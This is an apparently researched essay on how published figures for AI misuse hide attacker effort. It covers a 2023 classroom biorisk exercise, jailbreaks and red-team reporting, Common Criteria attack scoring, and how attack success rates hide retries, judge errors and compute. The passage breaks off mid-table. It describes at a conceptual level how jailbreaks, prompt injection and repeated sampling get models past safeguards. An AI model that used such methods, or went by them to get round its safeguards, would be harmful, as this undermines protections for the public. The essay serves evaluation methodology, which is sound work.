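# Hidden attacker effort in claims about how easy it is to misuse AI

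## What a claim of easy misuse leaves out

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as planning an attack on people or breaking into a computer network. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers study how hard misuse is and often publish the result as a single figure, such as a number of minutes, dollars or prompts. That figure may cover only a small part of the attacker effort, which is all the skill, time, failed attempts, computing power, money, equipment and access an attack takes. Hidden effort is whatever an attacker or tester used, or would still need, that the published claim leaves out.

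### One hour in a classroom

In 2023 a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a class of non-scientists one hour to see whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that by the end the participants had the names of four candidate viruses, an outline of how scientists make such viruses in a laboratory, links to published protocols, and some information about suppliers and about hiring others to do the work. They concluded from this that once somebody credibly identified a virus able to cause a pandemic, large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, would put it within reach of many people, including some who had barely trained in a laboratory or never had.

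The exercise was small, with three groups of three or four people. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions. At the end, each group reported what it had found and how much work the prompting had taken, and the paper's findings are based on those reports. The authors say openly that this was a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, but they say so in the methods section, while the hour appears in the abstract.

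No group worked without chatbots, so nobody knows how far the same people would have got in an hour with a search engine. Participants could also run ordinary searches on their own devices, and some of what they reported may have come from there. Nobody did any laboratory work either. Soice and colleagues say that the techniques were beyond the students' skills, and that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert all the way to reliably causing a pandemic, least of all in an hour. They attribute this mostly to how little the public knows about which viruses would cause one, and much less to the limits of the chatbots. That may be right, but an exercise without laboratory work cannot test it. The RAND Corporation and OpenAI later ran planning exercises with an internet-only comparison group, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues recount in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). *Measuring Mid-2025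 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed novices through eight weeks in a real laboratory, with and without AI.

The one-hour exercise does support a narrower claim, that people with no scientific background could get a coherent overview of a dangerous subject from the chatbots of 2023 with little resistance. But even the overview was incomplete, since the chatbots failed to mention a requirement for making one of the four viruses. The authors noticed the omission using expertise that isn't counted in the hour, and a reader without training probably would have missed it.

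### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red teams

Developers use safeguards to stop models from helping with harmful tasks. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and monitor accounts for suspicious use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In the classroom, the chatbots answered most questions without a jailbreak. Two of the three groups met occasional refusals and got past them using jailbreaks that other people had already posted online. The third group met no refusals.

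A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking, though studies differ on how many requests count as "most". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI says it has found one in every system it has tested. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to use a stricter definition. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model, meaning a method that bypasses the safeguards "very broadly" and opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. These statements concern different models and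 need not conflict, but readers can learn little from the word "universal" alone about how much an attacker gained.

Most of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from red teams, people whom a developer or institute hires or invites to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams are good at showing that a safeguard can fail, but their exercises usually provide much less evidence about what happens next. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with what motivated people could do using ordinary web search.

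### Discovery, reuse and completion

An attacker's work falls into three stages. Discovery effort is the one-time effort of finding a technique that works. Reuse effort is the effort of applying a technique that someone has already found. Completion effort is the work that remains between a model's harmful answer and actual harm. The classroom students' reuse effort was a quick web search. Strangers had done the discovery work, but nobody recorded how much effort it took, and nobody attempted the completion stage.

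The stages of misuse can take very different amounts of effort. Suppose an expert spends two weeks and 400 failed attempts finding a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, then posts it online. Anyone can then copy it and paste it into the model in a minute. The model produces technical instructions, but a skilled person needs another six months to turn them into something dangerous.

| Resource | Discovery | Reuse | Completion |
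|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Expert knowledge of how models fail | Copying and pasting | Professional training in the field concerned |
| Time | Two weeks | One minute | Six months |
| Attempts | 400 failures, then a success | One | Many, some of them slow and expensive |
| Computing power | Hundreds of queries | One query | Little or none |
| Money | Two weeks' pay and the model's fees | Close to nothing | Wages, materials and premises |
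| Equipment | A computer | A phone | A workshop or laboratory |
| Access | Accounts that survive hundreds of suspicious requests | The prompt and an account | Suppliers and controlled materials |

An attack takes one minute for someone who already has the prompt, two weeks for the first person to find one, and months for anyone who wants to do harm with the result. Reliability also depends on what is being measured. The finished prompt may work every time, even though the search that produced it succeeded once in 401 tries. A writer who gives any of these numbers without saying what it measures is accurate but tells the reader very little about the danger.

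The weight of each stage depends on how many people share the technique. If *n* people use the prompt before the developer blocks it, the average effort per person is

*D*/*n* + *R* + *C*,

where *D* is discovery, *R* is reuse and *C* is completion. Two weeks is about 80 working hours and six months is about 1,040. For a lone attacker, discovery makes up 7% of the total. For a thousand attackers it comes to less than five minutes each, and they still face the 1,040 hours. Now take away the completion stage, as with an abusive message that does its harm as soon as someone reads it. The lone attacker needs 80 hours and each of the thousand needs about six minutes. So publishing the prompt hardly changes the first kind of attack and transforms the second.

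The sum is crude, since it treats all hours as alike. A novice cannot match a specialist's 1,040 hours just by working longer. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack, and note that obtaining information is typically an early step in a long chain. The number *n* also depends partly on the developer. A company that hosts its own model can block a known prompt and send attackers back to the discovery stage. The developer of an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, cannot patch the copies already in circulation.

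Real measurements mix the stages too. AISI tested two models released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The first took an expert 10 minutes and the second took over 7 hours, which AISI presents as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. But in those 10 minutes the tester found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the 7 hours went into developing a new attack, so the figure compares reuse with discovery. It still fairly describes what an expert faced on the day of each test, and the lack of a ready-made attack on the second model may itself reflect better safeguards. Someone who obtained the finished attack would need much less than 7 hours, and AISI expects that a novice starting from scratch would need far longer. AISI also warns that a model's compliance does not show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use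 it.

### Errors in both directions

Quoting only the one minute leaves out the expert's two weeks and the specialist's six months of effort, which makes misuse look easier than it is.

People can also overestimate how hard misuse is, sometimes because a tester gives up early. If the expert in the example had stopped after 200 failures, they would have reported that the safeguards held, and an attacker with more patience or better tools would have proved them wrong. People also make this mistake when they assume that every attacker must repeat work that only has to be done once. A developer who says that breaking the model "takes an expert two weeks" is describing only the first attacker. Once the method is published, other attackers need only a minute.

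It is often unclear whether tests overestimate or underestimate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence, concludes this about tests of biological and chemical risk, because they generally examine one tool at a time while a real project might combine several. It also describes both kinds of error in tests of hacking, where a model may score too high because its training data included the test, or too low because the testers did not draw out its full ability. These mistakes can affect decisions about releasing a model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could have a red team estimate the effort an attacker needs, then use that estimate to model how much misuse a safeguard deters. If the estimate covers the wrong stage of the attacker's work, the risk figure will be wrong too.

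### When an easy attack adds nothing

Even a complete count of effort leaves out what the attacker could have done without the model. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools open to them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring it as a ratio,

*U* = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without AI still have search engines and other common tools. A value of 1 means that the model added nothing, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and the authors treat that as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. The flag needs a large comparison group to mean much. Ten people will more often than not all fail at a task that one person in twenty can do, and the zero would then come from luck. The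 ratio also hides the starting level, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give a 5.

The classroom exercise gives no value of *U* because it has no denominator. Studies that do have one show how much *U* depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, while Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many novices completed their laboratory workflow.

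An attack on a model's safeguards can be quick, cheap and reliable and still give the attacker nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, but many less capable models could identify the same ones, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly had not measured this. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same criticism of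 most current evaluations.

Under the same framework, a single comparison may not be enough, because a model that adds little at release can add more later if users retrain it in ways that weaken its protections. How much a model adds also depends on the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an ongoing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make skilled people more efficient or mainly let novices do what they could not do before. In the invented example, the instructions might save a specialist a few weeks of reading out of the six months. A novice would get the same instructions just as quickly but might be unable to carry them out.

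## How security engineering counts an attacker's effort

Security engineers were scoring attacker effort long before chatbots existed, mainly so that buyers could compare products. The most detailed method belongs to the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test products such as smartcards and operating systems, and national bodies certify the results. When a laboratory finds an attack that works, its evaluators estimate the "attack potential" it requires, a score for the time, skill, information, access and equipment an attacker would need. The scheme's maintenance board, CCMB, publishes the current rules in the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which matches the international standard ISO/IEC 18045.

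### Five factors and a total

Evaluators choose a level for each of five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
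| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack ruled out) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill. Knowledge of the target means information about the specific product, from what anyone can find online to secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access, how many copies of the product the attack uses up, and whether anyone is likely to notice. Needing access for less than a day counts as easy, less than a month as moderate, and longer as difficult.

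A total of 0 to 9 points counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. A product fails its evaluation if an attack succeeds within its claimed level of resistance. In CCMB's example, a successful 21-point attack fails a product with the highest claimed level of resistance, but a claim that the product withstands Moderate attackers can still hold.

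CCMB describes the points as "not mathematically proven" and expects evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. The basic model leaves out luck. Several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may also be easier to exploit together. CCMB assigns no points for motivation itself, but notes that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the skills and resources an attack needs.

### Separate scores for finding and repeating an attack

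The general method produces one total for the whole attack. Smartcard evaluators need more detail, because a criminal who works out how to break one bank card may be able to tell others how to break millions. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) therefore has two columns of points. "Identification" is the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds. "Exploitation" is the work of repeating it on another card. Evaluators assume that a different person does this, following step-by-step instructions from the discoverer. The two columns correspond closely to discovery effort and reuse effort.

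Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of extracting a secret key from a chip by statistical analysis. Identification takes an expert up to a month, with closely guarded design information and specialised equipment, and scores 17 points. Exploitation takes a proficient person less than a day, with public information and similar equipment, and scores 9 points. The total of 26 is Moderate on the smartcard scale, where ratings start at 16 points and High starts at 31. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the same points and bands for the European Union's certification scheme.

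Time counts for more in the exploitation column. More than a month of work adds 5 points in identification and 8 in exploitation, so a delay that every attacker faces raises the score more than one that only the discoverer faces. If the discoverer extracts a master key that opens every card, exploitation adds no points.

Several of the Joint Interpretation Library's rules address hidden effort. Laboratories often test special samples that have some protections switched off or contain secrets the laboratory already knows, and the rating includes up to 9 points for how hard it would be for an outsider to get such samples. Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, so they estimate how long a real attacker would need instead of reporting their own hours. They must also rate a technique as if someone outside the laboratory were performing it, even if their colleagues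 perfected it on an earlier product. AI red teams often have similar advantages, such as special access to a model or techniques left over from earlier tests, but they have no common rule for counting those advantages.

### Scoring the invented jailbreak

In the example from the opening section, an expert took two weeks and 400 failed attempts to find a prompt that anyone could then reuse in a minute. Neither scoring system was designed for chatbots, so the scores below involve some judgement.

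| Factor | General method, before publication | General method, after publication | Smartcard identification | Smartcard exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Under the general method, the jailbreak starts at 12 points, which is Enhanced-Basic, and falls to 0 once the prompt is online. The smartcard method gives 9 + 2 = 11, which is too low for any rating. Publication doesn't change this sum because the exploitation column already assumes that the instructions are available. The sum can still fall later, because once certification bodies decide that a type of attack is mature, developing it no longer adds points for time or expertise. That could remove 8 of the 11 points here.

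The totals of 12 and 11 look similar but come from different scales and lead to different ratings. The split between 9 and 2 is much more useful than either total for judging how much to worry about copycats.

One debatable entry can also change a rating. The 4 points for access depend on the developer watching for suspicious accounts, which gives two weeks of probing some risk. Without monitoring, access scores 0 and the total drops to 8, which is only Basic. The 400 failures affect the score only through the time they took. An attacker whose software made the same 400 attempts in an afternoon would get no points for time.

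Both methods also stop when the attacker defeats the product's protection, so they leave out the six months of skilled work that come afterwards. If an evaluator extended the general method to include that work, the total would be 35 points, made up of more than six months (19), experts in two fields (8), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4). With the published prompt, the total would be 27, made up of six months (17), one expert (6) and the same equipment (4). Both scores are rated Beyond High. The same jailbreak can therefore score 0, 12, 27 or 35 depending on which stages the evaluator counts, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which stages were counted.

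### Measuring effort instead of scoring it

Points record an evaluator's judgement, and some researchers have tried to measure effort directly. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, started from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Time works poorly for deliberate attacks, since a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach however weak it is. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, including money, time, experience, ability and any practice on other systems. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security function is

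*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that the system is still unbreached after an attacker has spent effort *e*. With enough data, an owner could state the average effort needed for a breach, or the chance of surviving an attack with a given budget. To get the risk over a year, the owner would also need to know how much effort attackers are likely to spend in that year.

In the simplest version, breaches arrive at a constant rate per unit of effort. Then

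*R*(*e*) = exp(−*e*/*m*),

where *m* is the average effort to a breach. If *m* is 80 hours, a 40-hour test will end without a breach 61% of the time, which the tester could easily mistake for strong security. The formula also implies that past failures teach the attacker nothing, since the chance of success in the next hour is always the same.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attackers behave this way, and gave the example of someone guessing passwords without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but after 990 failures the next guess has a 1 in 10 chance. The list of failed guesses is now valuable, and the attacker could sell it. The buyer might break in after a few guesses and truthfully report a very quick attack.

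They also pointed out that attackers learn from each other and invent attacks that the owner never imagined. After the first breach, some vulnerabilities allow many more with little effort. They therefore defined *E* only for the first breach through each vulnerability, so it measures the effort of discovery.

Testing these ideas required measuring the effort people spent attacking a real system. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which final-year computer engineering students in Sweden used ordinary user accounts to attack a network of 22 workstations. Other people were using the network at the time, and the researchers planted no weaknesses in it. They collected data from system monitoring and the students' own reports. They considered education, skill, experience, time and money the most important parts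 of effort, but had no obvious way to combine skill with the rest, so they chose students with similar expertise. That makes the students easier to compare, but the results give little indication of how a novice or a professional would do.

*An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996) describes a later experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded their activity. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on this and similar experiments to hypothesize that attacks have three phases. While attackers are learning, breaches are rare and mostly due to luck. They become much more common in a "standard attack" phase, then rare again in an "innovative" phase. During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution,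 as in the simple formula above.

This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to measure effort. If the standard phase consists mainly of known techniques, as its name suggests, the steady rate describes the reuse of techniques better than their discovery. Most of the hidden effort would be in the slow phases before and after, where breaches were too rare to follow the same pattern. Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen, in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, also doubted that a simple time variable could describe attacking, because attackers plan and reason strategically.

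### Prices, severity scores and attacker tiers

Money is one way to put skill, time and failure on a single scale. Stuart Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", using the market price of finding a new vulnerability in it. A company could offer a reward and keep raising it until someone reported a vulnerability. An unclaimed reward suggests that the cost is higher than the offer, as long as capable people know about the offer and would rather sell to the company than to a criminal. Once someone claims the reward, the amount paid suggests an upper limit on the cost.

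A market price can include the cost of failed attempts, which a report of one successful attack would omit. Suppose a researcher's time costs $100 an hour and each project takes 80 hours. A successful project appears to cost $8,000, but if only one project in four succeeds, the researcher has to charge $32,000 for each success to break even.

Real exploit prices are harder to interpret, because they also reflect what buyers will pay for secrecy and exclusive use. In 2019 the exploit broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. This price doesn't show how many hours the work takes, and a buyer would pay very little for the same method once it was public.

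The most widely used score for software flaws contains much less information about effort. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) has a base score for features of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users. One of these features is attack complexity, which can only be "low" or "high". In version 4.0, it reflects whether an attacker has to get around built-in defences, and the specification excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes. A flaw can therefore have low attack complexity even if exploiting it takes thousands of tries. This simplification is reasonable for a label that analysts must apply to huge numbers of flaws. A separate CVSS field records whether a working exploit is already in circulation.

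Security engineers can also describe attackers instead of attacks. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five tiers of attacker who might steal a model's weights, the internal parameters that make it work. The lowest tier is roughly one capable person with several days and up to $1,000, and the next is one person with several weeks and up to $10,000. Above them are ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, then 100 people with a year and $10 million. The highest tier has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The tiers also differ in the infrastructure and access that attackers already have.

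These descriptions list people, time and money separately, so readers can see what an attacker is supposed to have. But each tier combines resources that don't always come together, so a wealthy group with no technical skill fits none of the tiers well. The invented expert, who has two weeks, is closest to the second tier. Someone copying the published prompt needs far less than even an attacker in the lowest tier has.

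### How far to trust the points

The weakest part of the Common Criteria method is that it adds together the points for different factors. Three months of work and difficult access are both worth 10 points, although extra time may not help an attacker who can't get access. A layman who works for two months scores 7 and an expert who works for a day scores 6, yet many tasks that an expert can do in a day are beyond a layman after two months. CCMB says only that factors can replace each other "in varying degrees", and the option to rule an attack out entirely covers only the most extreme cases. The points also aren't proportional to effort. Going from one day to six months adds 17 points, so a 20-point attack isn't simply twice as hard as a 10-point one.

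Evaluators can also disagree about the levels. In CCMB's worked example, a login system uses numeric codes, and an attacker making 60 guesses an hour would need about 42 hours on average. CCMB calls access "easy" and gives the attack 1 point in total. But its table gives 1 point for 42 hours and another for easy access, which makes 2. Easy access is also supposed to last less than a day, and if 42 hours counts as moderate access, the total is 5. A total of 1 requires unlimited access, which might be fair since nobody controls the terminals. The choice doesn't matter for a system this weak, but a 4-point difference can easily move a stronger one into another band.

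Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence of disagreement about CVSS in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. They asked 59 people to rescore flaws they had scored in an earlier survey, and 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. A small difference between two scores therefore means very little.

Scores also go out of date. The Joint Interpretation Library classifies equipment mainly by price: above €200,000 is bespoke, and €10,000 to €200,000 is specialised. If the price of a machine falls from €250,000 to €150,000, an attack that uses it loses 4 points across the two columns. A card that needed a 31-point attack would drop from High to Moderate without any change to the card. According to the Library, its tool list will probably need revising as computing power grows and tools become cheaper and easier to find.

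Supporters of scoring can accept all this and still argue that a rough shared scale is better than an unstated one. CCMB concedes that its approach can't cover every circumstance but expects it to give a better indication of resistance to attack. The smartcard table was introduced partly to make results comparable between laboratories, according to a presentation by CESTI LETI, a French testing laboratory. Smartcard evaluators have to justify their ratings in writing, and the developer can challenge the ratings before the certification body decides.

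This is a good argument for publishing the entries, but a weaker one for relying on the total. A reader who thinks access was harder than the evaluator assumed can change that entry and recalculate, which nobody can do with a claim that a jailbreak "took minutes". But AI researchers would need finer steps than the Common Criteria provides, whether to report effort or to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The UK AI Security Institute's two jailbreaks took 10 minutes and more than 7 hours, yet both would score 0 for time under the general method because they took less than a day.

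## How attack success rates hide retries and computing power

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to comply with within a stated number of attempts. A researcher runs the attack on a list of perhaps 100 requests that a model should refuse, and a "judge", usually another AI model, decides which answers count as harmful. If 64 of the 100 requests lead to at least one harmful answer, the success rate is 64%. The rate counts requests, not attempts, so a success on the fiftieth try raises it as much as a success on the first.

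A reader who sees only that 64% can't tell how much work went into it. Suppose the researcher spent two weeks writing ten prompt designs and discarded nine. The remaining design got up to 50 attempts at each request, and a helper model reworded the prompt every time. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the researcher sent about 3,200 prompts to the target model and ran the helper and the judge about 3,200 times each. Testing the nine discarded designs the same way could have taken up to 45,000 more prompts.

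### What retries do to the percentage

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then *k* attempts produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

because the attacker fails only by failing *k* times in a row. A success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so its expected cost is the price of an attempt divided by *p*. With a 2% chance and a price of 10 cents, that is 50 attempts and $5.

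| Attempts allowed per request | Success rate | Average attempts used per request | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 | 50 |
| 50 | 64% | 32 | 50 |
| 200 | 98% | 49 | 50 |

The success rate rises from 2% to 98% only because the attacker makes more attempts. The model is equally hard to break in every row.

Real attempts are often not independent. An attacker may learn from each failure, and a company may stop the attack early by suspending the account. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a failed prompt achieves nothing. Requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 2%, but 200 attempts per request break only about 50% of the requests, compared with about 98% if every request had a 2% chance.

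In published tests, success rates also rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an older Anthropic model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, it would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. For the later Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, compared with practically 100% if the attempts were independent. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed.

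Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success and estimate how those chances are spread. If a tester has measured a success rate *S* after *n* attempts, their forecast for a larger number *N* is

1 − (1 − *S*)(*n*/*N*)ᵃ,

where *a* depends on the spread, and a smaller *a* means that extra attempts help less. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In their tests, forecasts made from 100 attempts missed the true rate at 1,000 by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A ranking of attacks may therefore hold only for the budget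 that produced it.

Some attackers need a technique that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*ᵏ, which falls as *k* grows. A prompt that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The usual rate suits discovery, where one success is enough, but the stricter rate is more useful for judging whether the next person can rely on the prompt.

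### Choosing which result to print

Many attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often publish the result for only one or a few of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack with 36 different settings on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on 16%, but every request succeeded with at least one setting. For a different attack with nine settings, the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average setting on 39.7%, while 88% of requests succeeded with at least one setting.

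They propose that researchers publish the combined reach along with a measure of how unusual the best result is,

(best rate − average rate) / best rate.

This is 0 when all settings do equally well and approaches 1 when a single setting accounts for nearly all the successes. For the attack with 36 settings, it is 0.80.

The 81% success rate is a fair estimate for an attacker who already knows the best setting. The researchers used 3,600 queries to test all 36 settings, although a more efficient search might have found the best one with far fewer. An attacker who picked a setting at random would succeed about a fifth as often, so the 81% makes the attack look too easy for them. It also understates the success of an attacker willing to try all 36 settings.

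### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence), and each study must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that their method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers per request with their own method and selected the most promising one, but generated only one final answer per request with the rival. Even if each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. Chouldechova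 and colleagues liken Huang's comparison to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that repeated attempts can account for much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack.

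*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the attack budget can reverse which of two attacks appears more effective. Against the Vicuna model, a rewriting attack that could generate up to 25 answers per request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for a template attack that generated one. When the researchers limited both to five answers, the template attack's success rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The experiment used only 50 requests, and the researchers don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

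Equal budgets still aren't enough if the judge makes mistakes. For one attempt per request, the rate that a study can expect to report is

(share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

A judge can make one of two equally vulnerable models look safer by making different mistakes about each, even if it is right 80% of the time on both. For example, two models might both give harmful answers to 50% of requests. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the reported attack success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 46%.

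Retries give a judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a successful attack. A judge that makes this mistake on 1% of harmless answers would, over 100 independent attempts per request, record a success on 63% of requests even if the model never complied. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. The success rate was 100% under a crude judge that only looks for the wording of refusals, 50% under a stricter AI judge, and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading of the answers. Both judges had recorded 0% with a single attempt, so repetition did matter, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across three models, one family of attacks scored 96.0% under the crude judge and 2.7% under the stricter one. When the researchers read 50 of the answers to these attacks, they found that 31 merely restated the request.

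The choice of test requests can also make a success rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test for forbidden behaviour. They found only one where complying would clearly break the relevant policy. An attack that succeeds on the other nine may not have got past any safeguard.

### Counting operations instead of queries

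Two attacks that each use ten queries can require very different amounts of computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures effort in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers similarly, by the computation needed to break them.

A model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers add up the operations used by the target model, any helper model and the judge, including the extra calculations that some attacks perform on the target's internal parameters. To show how quickly the risk grows as an attacker uses more computing power, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations used so far. They call these plots risk-compute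 or risk-pressure curves.

The paper summarises each curve with two numbers. The first is the computing power needed to break 50% of the requests, which it sets to infinity if the attack never reaches 50% within its budget. The second is average efficiency, meant to be the risk gained per operation. The printed formula for average efficiency divides the area under the curve by the total computing power used, which gives an average success rate with no units. The reported results are in risk per trillion operations, so readers can't reproduce them from that formula.

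The study covers ten models from three families, with up to 8 billion parameters, and two standard sets of harmful requests. It tests a gradient attack that searches using the model's internal parameters, a refinement attack in which a helper model revises the prompt, and a template attack that uses ready-made prompts. Each attack could make at most ten queries per request. For some of the results, the table shows how many trillions of operations were needed to reach 50% success, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

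| Model | Gradient attack | Refinement attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after the first training stage | Never (31%) | Never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after the final stage | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
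| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, same size with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

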